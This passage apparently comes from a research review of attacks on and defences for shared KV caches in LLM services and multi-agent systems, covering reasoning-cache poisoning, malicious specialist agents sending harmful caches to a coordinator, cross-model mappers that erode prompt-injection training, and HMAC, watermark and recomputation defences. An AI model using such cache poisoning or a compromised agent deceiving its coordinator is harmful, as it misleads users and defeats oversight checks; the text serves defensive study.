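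*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes an attack on services that store caches of earlier reasoning to help with later questions. The attacker uses the chat interface to make the model produce a misleading line of reasoning followed by a harmless-looking answer. The service discards the reasoning but keeps the answer's cache, which the reasoning has already influenced. The attack succeeded up to 79% of the time when the attacker knew the later question exactly, and up to 46% of the time in a realistic retrieval system.

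A common detector of injected instructions flagged only 1% of the stored answers. But the stored text still contained the wrong answer that the attacker wanted, so checking its factual accuracy might have caught more.

### Agents that exchange caches

Language model agents can divide a task and exchange results, usually as text. Agents built on the same model can instead pass each other their KV caches, which carry more information than text and save the receiver from processing the text again.

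Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, studied a group of agents in which each specialist holds part of the evidence and sends a coordinator a short written statement and a full cache. The coordinator answered 22 of 65 questions correctly using the caches, compared with 15 when the agents exchanged only text. In 10 of the 21 correct cases the researchers examined, removing one essential specialist changed the answer, so the caches carried evidence the coordinator needed.

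A malicious specialist can send a plausible statement with a harmful cache. Either randomly corrupting the cache or greatly enlarging its values reduced the score almost to zero. Checks on the written statements missed these attacks because the statements had not changed. Rejecting caches of abnormal size stopped the crude attacks, but it failed against an attacker who knew the coordinator's weights and kept the cache at a normal size. That attack lowered the number of correct answers from 21 to 5 and was never detected.

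Brito and Baquero then tested authentication. Before sending a cache, the system computes an HMAC, a code that depends on a secret key and on every byte of the message. The code also covers the specialist's identity, the session and the written statement, so an attacker cannot attach a valid cache to another statement. The system accepted all 774 legitimate caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. This is expected of a standard cryptographic method and mainly shows that the implementation works. As Brito and Baquero acknowledge, a compromised specialist can still sign a harmful cache, and the coordinator will accept it.

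In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) tried to close this gap with a watermark. Each agent adds a faint pattern to its keys and values, determined by a secret key and the input. A verifier checks whether the pattern is intact. Over 1,500 transfers, the system detected all tampering without a false alarm. It also identified all 17 layers that an attacker had changed and wrongly flagged none of the other 19. The watermark did not measurably affect accuracy, which was 92.4% with it and 92.0% without it on a set of school mathematics problems.

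The watermark does not fully protect against a compromised agent. Beheshti and Xu write that even a compromised agent cannot produce a valid watermark without the secret key, but each agent holds its own key and can mark a false cache with it. They acknowledge this in their threat model and say that checks further down the chain partly cover it. Later caches still contain the earlier agents' entries, so the verifier can detect whether an agent in the middle altered what it received, but not whether that agent's own contribution is honest.

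### Caches translated between different models

Agents built on different models can't read each other's caches directly, so researchers train a mapper that translates one model's keys and values into another's. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how this translation affects safety training. In one example, a coding assistant has a smaller, cheaper model read a web page that may contain instructions planted by an attacker, then receives that model's cache through a mapper.

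The main model was Meta-SecAlign-8B, which its developers had trained to ignore instructions in untrusted material. The attacker only had to plant instructions in the material's text. When Meta-SecAlign-8B read the material itself, it followed 0.4% of them. When a three-billion-parameter model read the material and passed its cache to Meta-SecAlign-8B, the latter followed about 30% with four standard mappers and 44.2% with another.

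Passing requests for harmful content through another model also raised their success rate by up to 24.6 percentage points, without any further attack. In one test, an attacker who knew all the weights and searched for a suffix through the mapper succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for GCG run directly on the same model.

In the web-page example, no one tampers with the cache. The smaller model computes it correctly, the mapper translates it as designed, and any authentication code would be valid. The failure arises because the main model's training applies to text that it processes itself, but here it receives states that another model computed.

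Baser and colleagues propose a correction that the receiving model applies to every translated cache. When the attacker controlled the first model, the correction brought the success rate of harmful requests to within 4.5 percentage points of the rate without a cache transfer, with almost no loss of usefulness. An attacker who fine-tuned the first model to defeat the correction still succeeded, but with considerable drawbacks.

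### What a check on the state can establish

These results come from simulations, locally run models and researchers' own equipment. They show that the attacks are possible under the stated conditions, but not whether anyone has used them against a working service.

In all of these systems, some or all of the harmful change is outside the text that a filter checks when the victim's request arrives. Defences have to act on the hidden state instead, and each has a limit.

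| Defence | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Changes after the sender computed the code | A harmful state from the sender |
| Isolation | Reuse of another user's cache | Hardware faults, and attackers within the same group |
| Checksums and ECC | Most accidental or induced bit flips | A state that was harmful when stored |
| Recomputation from text | Use of a state that someone else supplied | Misleading text |

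A plain checksum suits bit flips because the attacker can't choose a matching checksum. Someone with write access to the whole cache could replace the checksum too, so that case calls for a secret key. All four defences also miss a bit that flips after the check or the recomputation. Verifying immediately before use, as Yamamoto and Matsuura do, leaves less time for this to happen but does not rule it out.

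Recomputation is the only one of the four that removes the need to trust the sender's hidden state, but it loses the time that sharing was meant to save. Mappers can reduce the time before a model starts to answer by a factor of 2.7 to 25. Recomputation also isn't always possible. A vehicle cannot recompute another vehicle's feature map without that vehicle's lidar scan, and a coordinator may not have a specialist's evidence.

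Agents that can fall back on text may lose little accuracy. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, Brito and Baquero's coordinator answered 47 correctly with genuine caches and 16 under attack. It answered 46 correctly when the system detected a replaced cache and used the specialist's written statement instead.
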